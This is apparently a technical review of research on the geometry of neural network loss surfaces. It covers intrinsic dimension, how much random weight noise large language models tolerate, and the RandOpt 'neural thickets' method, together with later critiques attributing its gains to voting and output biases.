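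Li and colleagues also measured the intrinsic dimension of 20 fully connected networks of different sizes on MNIST. It varied by only a third, although the number of weights varied 24-fold. Extra weights therefore mostly add directions in which a solution can move without performing worse, which fits the idea that curved low-loss paths exist because networks have spare capacity.

However, the CIFAR-10 networks in the table only had to classify about half the test images correctly to count as solutions. Matching a well-tuned network's performance exactly can take nearly as many dimensions as the network has weights.

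### A few training steps make solutions easier to hit

Larsen, Fort and colleagues (2021), in *How many degrees of freedom do we need to train deep networks*, studied how the starting point affects the number of dimensions needed for training. They trained three small image classifiers in random slices of weight space, varying the number of dimensions and repeating each setting up to ten times. As the number of dimensions passed a threshold, the chance of reaching a given training accuracy jumped from near 0 to near 1.

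They then trained the full network for 4, 8 or 16 steps before restricting training to a random slice. For high target accuracies, the threshold generally fell with more of these steps, and their ResNet-20 followed the same trend. In the branching experiments, ResNet-20 became stable to SGD noise only at about step 2,000, so solutions become easier to hit long before training reaches that stability.

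A simple case shows the geometry. Suppose the network has D weights and the low-loss region is a ball of radius r, whose centre is a distance R from the start. A random d-dimensional slice through the start passes the centre at a distance of about R√(1 − d/D), so it hits the ball if

d > D(1 − r²/R²)

With D = 10,000, r = 8 and R = 10, this takes 3,600 dimensions. If a little ordinary training first reduces the distance R to 9, it takes only 2,100. Larsen and colleagues compare this to looking in a random direction in the night sky, where you are more likely to see the moon the closer you are to it.

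For regions of any shape, they used Gordon's escape theorem, a result from high-dimensional geometry. It replaces D × r²/R² with the region's "local angular dimension", which measures how much of the view from the starting point the region fills. The number of dimensions needed is D minus the local angular dimension. For a bowl-shaped loss, they estimated the angular dimension with the same sum over curvatures that Paul, Chen and colleagues later used to predict how many weights one round of pruning can remove.

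A small intrinsic dimension therefore requires a huge low-loss region. If the region in the MNIST example were a ball, its radius would have to be 99.8% of the distance from the initialisation to its centre for 750 random dimensions out of 199,210 to be enough. The real region is more likely stretched along a great many flat directions.

In the two-weight model, the solutions form the curve w₁w₂ = 1, and a one-dimensional slice is a straight line through the starting point. Half of all lines through the origin hit the curve. The share is 55% from (0.5, 0.5), 59% after two steps of gradient descent, and 74% after six steps, at (0.9, 0.9). The share changes only because the starting point moves, since the surface is the same in every case.

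Larsen and colleagues also tried non-random slices. They trained the full network once, found the directions in which its weights had moved most, and trained again from the start in only those directions. Between 20 and 60 dimensions were enough to match the full network's accuracy. Like the mask in a lottery ticket, these directions depend on information from the end of training, so nobody could have picked them in advance.

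### Fine-tuning with a few hundred free numbers

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method of Li and colleagues to pre-trained language models. They also let each layer scale its share of the change, which uses one of the free values for each layer. Two of their tasks were MRPC, where the model decides whether two sentences mean the same, and QQP, the Quora question task. The table gives the number of free values needed to reach 90% of the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

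| Model | MRPC | QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has about 355 million weights, so 207 dimensions is less than one per million. This looks slightly better than it is, because a model only has to reach 90% of ordinary fine-tuning's accuracy. If ordinary fine-tuning gets 90% of the answers right, a model needs only 81% to pass, so its error rate can nearly double, from 10% to 19%.

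The comparison with the image networks of Li and colleagues doesn't isolate the effect of pre-training, since the tasks and networks are different. Aghajanyan and colleagues ran a better test by keeping the architecture and tasks the same and varying the amount of pre-training. They pre-trained RoBERTa-Base from scratch for 200,000 steps and measured the intrinsic dimension of six tasks every 10,000 steps, and it fell throughout. They compared each checkpoint with its own fully fine-tuned version, so later checkpoints needed fewer dimensions even though they usually had to reach a higher score.

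They also compared more than a dozen published models and found that larger ones usually needed fewer dimensions on MRPC. Those models differ in their training data and methods as well as in size, so the trend is weaker evidence than the RoBERTa run.

*Can Bayesian Optimization Efficiently Find a Strong Single Expert in Neural Thickets?* (Cendra, Ezzerg and colleagues, 2026) cites TinyLoRA, a method that brought a Qwen2.5 language model to 91% on the GSM8K mathematics problems by using rewards for correct answers to train only 13 numbers.

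A random guess can be very unlikely to work even when the intrinsic dimension is low. In the example with 1,000 weights, a slice with ten dimensions contains a solution, but training still has to find it. If a random point in the slice had an independent one in ten chance of meeting each of the ten conditions, only about one point in ten billion would meet them all. Whether one can guess good weights near a pre-trained model is therefore a separate question.

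### How much random change a language model tolerates

*Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* measures how randomly changing every weight of a trained language model affects its performance. The researchers took models already trained to follow instructions and added Gaussian noise to the weights, meaning random numbers from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation σ. They then scored the models on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and refusing harmful requests.

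For Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, the general knowledge and mathematics scores stayed exactly the same up to σ = 0.0015. The programming score changed as follows.

| σ, in thousandths | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming score | 88% | 89% | 86% | 80% | 74% | 45% | 0% |

The sharp edge depends partly on the scoring. Each answer counts as right or wrong, so a model's confidence in every answer can drop slightly without lowering its score. When the researchers instead measured the probability that the model gave to correct text, the surface was smooth. The scoring doesn't fully explain the flat part, however, because the noise often changed the wording of an answer while its conclusion stayed correct.

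The region of tolerated noise grew with model size. It was barely visible in the 0.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, and nearly twice as wide at 32 billion weights as at 7 billion. It also widened during pre-training in a small GPT-2 model. This conflicts with Springer and colleagues, who found that a fixed amount of noise does more damage after longer pre-training. The two groups used different models and measures, which may explain the difference.

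Random noise does less harm than a change of the same length in the worst direction. When the researchers searched for the most harmful direction, every score collapsed at the smallest step they tried. Random noise with σ = 0.003 moves the 7 billion weights of Qwen2.5-7B a total distance of about 0.003 × √7,000,000,000, or 251, but it moves them only about 0.003 along any given direction. A network can therefore survive a large random change even if a tiny step in the wrong direction would ruin it. This fits the curvature measurements, where most directions are flat and a few are very steep.

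### From tolerated noise to harm from fine-tuning

Fine-tuning doesn't move the weights at random, so tolerance of noise does not automatically protect a model from it. The researchers proved a bound that links the two. Let S be the model's average score, between 0 and 1, after adding noise of size σ to its weights. If fine-tuning moves the weights a distance d in any direction, then

S after ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(S before) − d/σ)

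Here Φ(x) is the probability that a random number from the standard bell curve is below x, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. Adding noise to the old weights gives a cloud of possible models, and adding it to the new weights gives another. If the distance between the centres is small compared with σ, the clouds overlap almost completely, so their average scores can't differ much. A wider tolerated region allows a larger σ, and doubling σ doubles the distance the weights can move with the same guarantee.

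The guarantee is very weak for real fine-tuning. With σ = 0.003 and a starting score of 90%, the guaranteed minimum score is 83% if the weights move by 0.001, 61% if they move by 0.003, and 2% if they move by 0.01. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B on the Alpaca instruction dataset at a learning rate of 0.00001 moved its weights by 3.14.

That is far less than 251, and the researchers argue that ordinary fine-tuning is safe because it stays inside the tolerated region. But 251 is a limit for random directions, and the harm from a move depends on its direction. Training on a set of harmful requests moved the weights by only 0.071, yet a direction learned from the same dataset in ten steps quickly destroyed the model's refusals and left its other scores intact. The size of the region is also somewhat uncertain, because the paper gives the noise level for the refusal score as 0.003, 0.01 and 0.03 in different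 places.

A training experiment gives more practical support. The researchers pre-trained one GPT-2 model normally and another with noise added to its weights at each step, then fine-tuned both on Alpaca. Fine-tuning raised the loss on web text from 2.94 to 3.49 in the normal model and from 2.97 to 3.37 in the one trained with noise. Both learned the new task at nearly the same speed. Watts and colleagues similarly reduced forgetting by pre-training for a flatter loss surface.

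### How often random changes improve a model

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, measured how often random noise improves a model. They defined solution density as the probability that noise raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the model's score on a task, θ its weights and ε Gaussian noise, with σ = 0.001 in these measurements. The tests covered Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion weights. The density rose with model size at every margin tested, including a gain of 5%. With a margin of zero, it rose from 0% of the changed models at the smallest size to 64% at the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown, where the model must combine given numbers to reach a target.

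The results at higher margins are better evidence of improvement than the zero-margin figures. If the noise has no effect on a model's ability, the changed model should match or beat the original about half the time, because sampled answers vary by chance. Larger models tolerate more noise, so the zero-margin density should rise to about half as models grow, even if no nearby model is truly better.

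Gan and Isola also asked whether the same changes help on every task. They ranked 500 changed models on each of seven tasks, calculated the correlation between the rankings for each pair of tasks, and subtracted the average correlation from 1. A value near 0 means the same models do best on every task, and a value near 1 means the rankings are unrelated. The value rose with model size. They conclude that large models are surrounded by specialists, which improve on one task and get worse on others.

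The rankings would also be unrelated if the changes did nothing and the ranks were luck. If better results on one task consistently came with worse results on the others, the correlations would be negative and the value would be above 1, up to about 1.17 for seven tasks. A rise towards 1 is therefore compatible with specialists but doesn't show that they exist.

### A small model of the same effect

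To find out what produces good neighbours, Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue one-dimensional curves. It predicted the next value from a short stretch of a curve, then used its own predictions to continue. After each of three kinds of pre-training, they tried 1,000 random changes to the network's weights, testing it on a straight line.

Without pre-training, noise of the usual size had almost no effect on the network's predictions. Larger noise changed them but did not produce good continuations. After pre-training on a mixture of sine waves, lines, square waves and other shapes, the noise produced many different continuations, and some followed the line well. After pre-training only on lines, the network's predictions were already almost perfect, so noise could not improve them.

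The mixed network could not identify the type of curve from the short stretch. Noise probably shifted its output towards one of the shapes it had already learned. On this reading, random changes work when a model can already produce the right answer but doesn't do so reliably. Gan and Isola leave open whether the same mechanism explains the results in language models.

### Guess, select and vote

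They turned the finding into a training method called RandOpt:

1. Make 5,000 copies of a pre-trained model and add different Gaussian noise to each.
2. Score each copy on 200 training questions.
3. Keep the best 50.
4. Give each new question to all 50 and choose the most common answer.

PPO and GRPO are reinforcement learning methods that reward correct answers. With the same amount of computation for training, RandOpt beat both on five of seven tasks with OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. It scored 85.0% on Countdown, against 69.0% for PPO and 68.5% for GRPO. GRPO was clearly better at sorting chemical reactions into ten types, scoring 51.0% against RandOpt's 43.0%.

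RandOpt took a vote among 50 answers, while the other two methods each gave one. When Gan and Isola also took a vote among the reinforcement learning models' answers, reinforcement learning and RandOpt both reached about 79% on Countdown. RandOpt failed on untrained language models of every size tested, and it could not improve the smallest pre-trained ones.

They also checked what kinds of mistakes RandOpt corrected. On GSM8K with the 3-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model, 12.3% of the test questions went from a wrong number to the right one. Another 19.0% already had the right number but in a format the checker rejected, so about 60% of the gain came from formatting. These figures imply that the original model scored about 56% in this test, well below the 79.8% in the paper's main results, so the two tests presumably used different scoring. GRPO also gained a lot from better formatting.

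Voting can raise accuracy without improving any model. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 40% of the time and each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. A single try usually fails, but in 50 tries the right answer should appear about 20 times and each wrong one about 5 times, so the vote is almost always right.

Cendra and colleagues ran RandOpt with 1,000 copies of smaller Qwen2.5 models and compared the best single copy with a vote among the best 20, which shows how much of the gain comes from voting. The table gives accuracy on test questions, in percent. MATH-500 is a set of competition problems.

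| Task and model size (weights) | Original model | Best single copy | Vote among 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 12.2 | 14.6 | 36.0 |
| Countdown, 3 billion | 15.5 | 18.9 | 50.1 |
| GSM8K, 0.5 billion | 43.8 | 44.0 | 47.1 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 61.5 | 66.1 | 72.4 |
| MATH-500, 1.5 billion | 41.0 | 39.8 | 53.6 |

The best single copy was at most a few points better than the original, and on MATH-500 it was worse. Some of the apparent improvement during selection was luck. In one GSM8K search, the top candidates' scores on the 200 selection questions rose from about 80% to 88%, but their test accuracy stayed at about 68%.

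In their main experiment, Cendra and colleagues searched within 64 random directions, using a statistical model to predict which weights to try next instead of choosing them at random. With 200 candidates, this method roughly matched or beat RandOpt with 1,000 when each method chose one model. In one run on Countdown, it found a single 3-billion-weight model that scored 34.5%, more than twice the original's accuracy. Much better models can therefore exist near the original, but the researchers could not find the region containing this one again, even when they searched the same 64 directions.

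### Random changes to the outputs alone

In *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026) reproduced the large gains but dispute the explanation. They first changed only part of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct. On Countdown, the original model scored 66.6% and RandOpt scored 90.8%. Changing a single block of layers recovered much of this gain. Within the first block, changing any one component recovered at least 85% of it.

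Dufour and colleagues then randomly changed the model's token scores and left its weights unchanged. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the simplest way to generate text is to pick the token with the highest score. They drew one random number for each token in the vocabulary and added it to that token's score at every step and on every question. Each set of random numbers was one candidate. They tested the candidates on the same kind of selection questions, kept the best 50 and combined their answers by voting.

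Such a bias can help for mundane reasons. If a model often leaves out the marker that the answer checker looks for, a bias towards that marker corrects the mistake on every question. A bias can also tip the model towards a different method when two are almost equally likely.

The table gives the accuracy of OLMo-3-7B-Instruct in percent. The first column is for a single answer, and the others are for votes among 50. The candidates with changed weights came from 5,000 tries, and those with output biases came from 1,000.

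| Task | Original model | Vote among ordinary samples | Changed weights | Output biases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6 | 92.1 | 91.7 | 90.7 |
| GSM8K | 87.5 | 89.4 | 89.8 | 91.9 |
| MATH-500 | 63.3 | 77.7 | 80.7 | 81.3 |
| Olympiad problems | 38.0 | 49.8 | 48.3 | 52.5 |
| Python programming | 64.3 | 74.4 | 76.1 | 73.2 |
| Ordering the sentences of a story | 65.2 | 65.3 | 65.6 | 65.8 |
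| Chemical reactions | 28.6 | 36.3 | 42.6 | 42.7 |

Output biases did at least as well as changed weights on most tasks. Across four model sizes, they did better in 13 of 15 comparisons on reasoning tasks and were within 0.6 points in the other two. They usually did worse on programming, stories and chemistry. When both methods had 5,000 tries, the differences were not statistically significant in 22 of 28 comparisons.

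The vote among ordinary samples accounts for most of the gain for this model, with no random weight changes and no selection. Gan and Isola had run a similar comparison and reported only 66.8% on Countdown, against the 92.1% that Dufour and colleagues obtained. The result evidently depends heavily on how the answers are sampled, and the weaker baseline made RandOpt's advantage look larger than it was.

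Selection still matters for weaker models. With the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, RandOpt reached 37.4% and ordinary voting at most 34.3%. Selection can also reward guessing the most common answer. On the chemistry task, RandOpt with the same model gave the most common reaction type for 76% of the test questions. It scored 24.9%, more than ordinary voting but less than the 31.9% from always giving that type.

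### Why small weight changes act like output biases

If the change to the weights is small enough, the token scores change approximately linearly, as in the neural tangent kernel but around pre-trained weights instead of random ones. A random change anywhere in the network then shifts the scores randomly. Unlike a fixed output bias, this shift depends on the input text.

Dufour and colleagues tested the approximation on OLMo-3-7B-Instruct by counting how often it reproduced a change in the model's preferred token. It reproduced 90% of the changes at σ = 0.001, 76% at 0.002, 47% at 0.004 and 25% at 0.006. The programming score of Qwen2.5-7B, a different model of about the same size, also collapsed between 0.004 and 0.006. Within the tolerated region, random noise may therefore mostly lead the model to choices it was already close to making.

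They ran a related test on images, using DINOv3, a vision model with 6.7 billion weights. They changed its weights at random and trained a new output layer for each copy. On a bird dataset with misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst-performing group of images rose by only 0.3 points. Adding random biases to the unchanged model's class scores raised it by 5.0 points, as did a simple correction for how often the model predicted each class. This test differs from the language experiments because its output layer was new, while theirs came from pre-training.

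### What is left of the claim about the surface

Dufour and colleagues do not dispute that many random changes leave a large model as good as before, or that larger models tolerate more noise. They say that their results don't rule out useful structure around pre-trained weights. But the idea that RandOpt works because it finds specialised models there has lost most of its support, because output biases get similar results without moving to any other point on the loss surface.

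The failure of random guessing around untrained weights is weaker evidence about the loss surface than it seems. An untrained language model almost never produces a right answer, so neither voting nor output biases would help it. The difference between the two starting points could come entirely from what the pre-trained model learned in pre-training.

The intrinsic dimension results don't have this problem, because Aghajanyan and colleagues trained one model at a time, without voting. The number of directions they needed fell during pre-training, which is better evidence that pre-training brings a network closer to solutions of new tasks or widens the low-loss regions around them. It doesn't show whether those solutions share a basin. One could test this by fine-tuning the same model in two different random slices and measuring the loss barrier between the two fine-tuned models.

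The critique also covers only models with up to 7 billion weights, while Gan and Isola found the highest density at 32 billion. At that size, a fair test would choose the best single copy on one set of questions, score it on another, and compare it with the best of an equal number of output biases.
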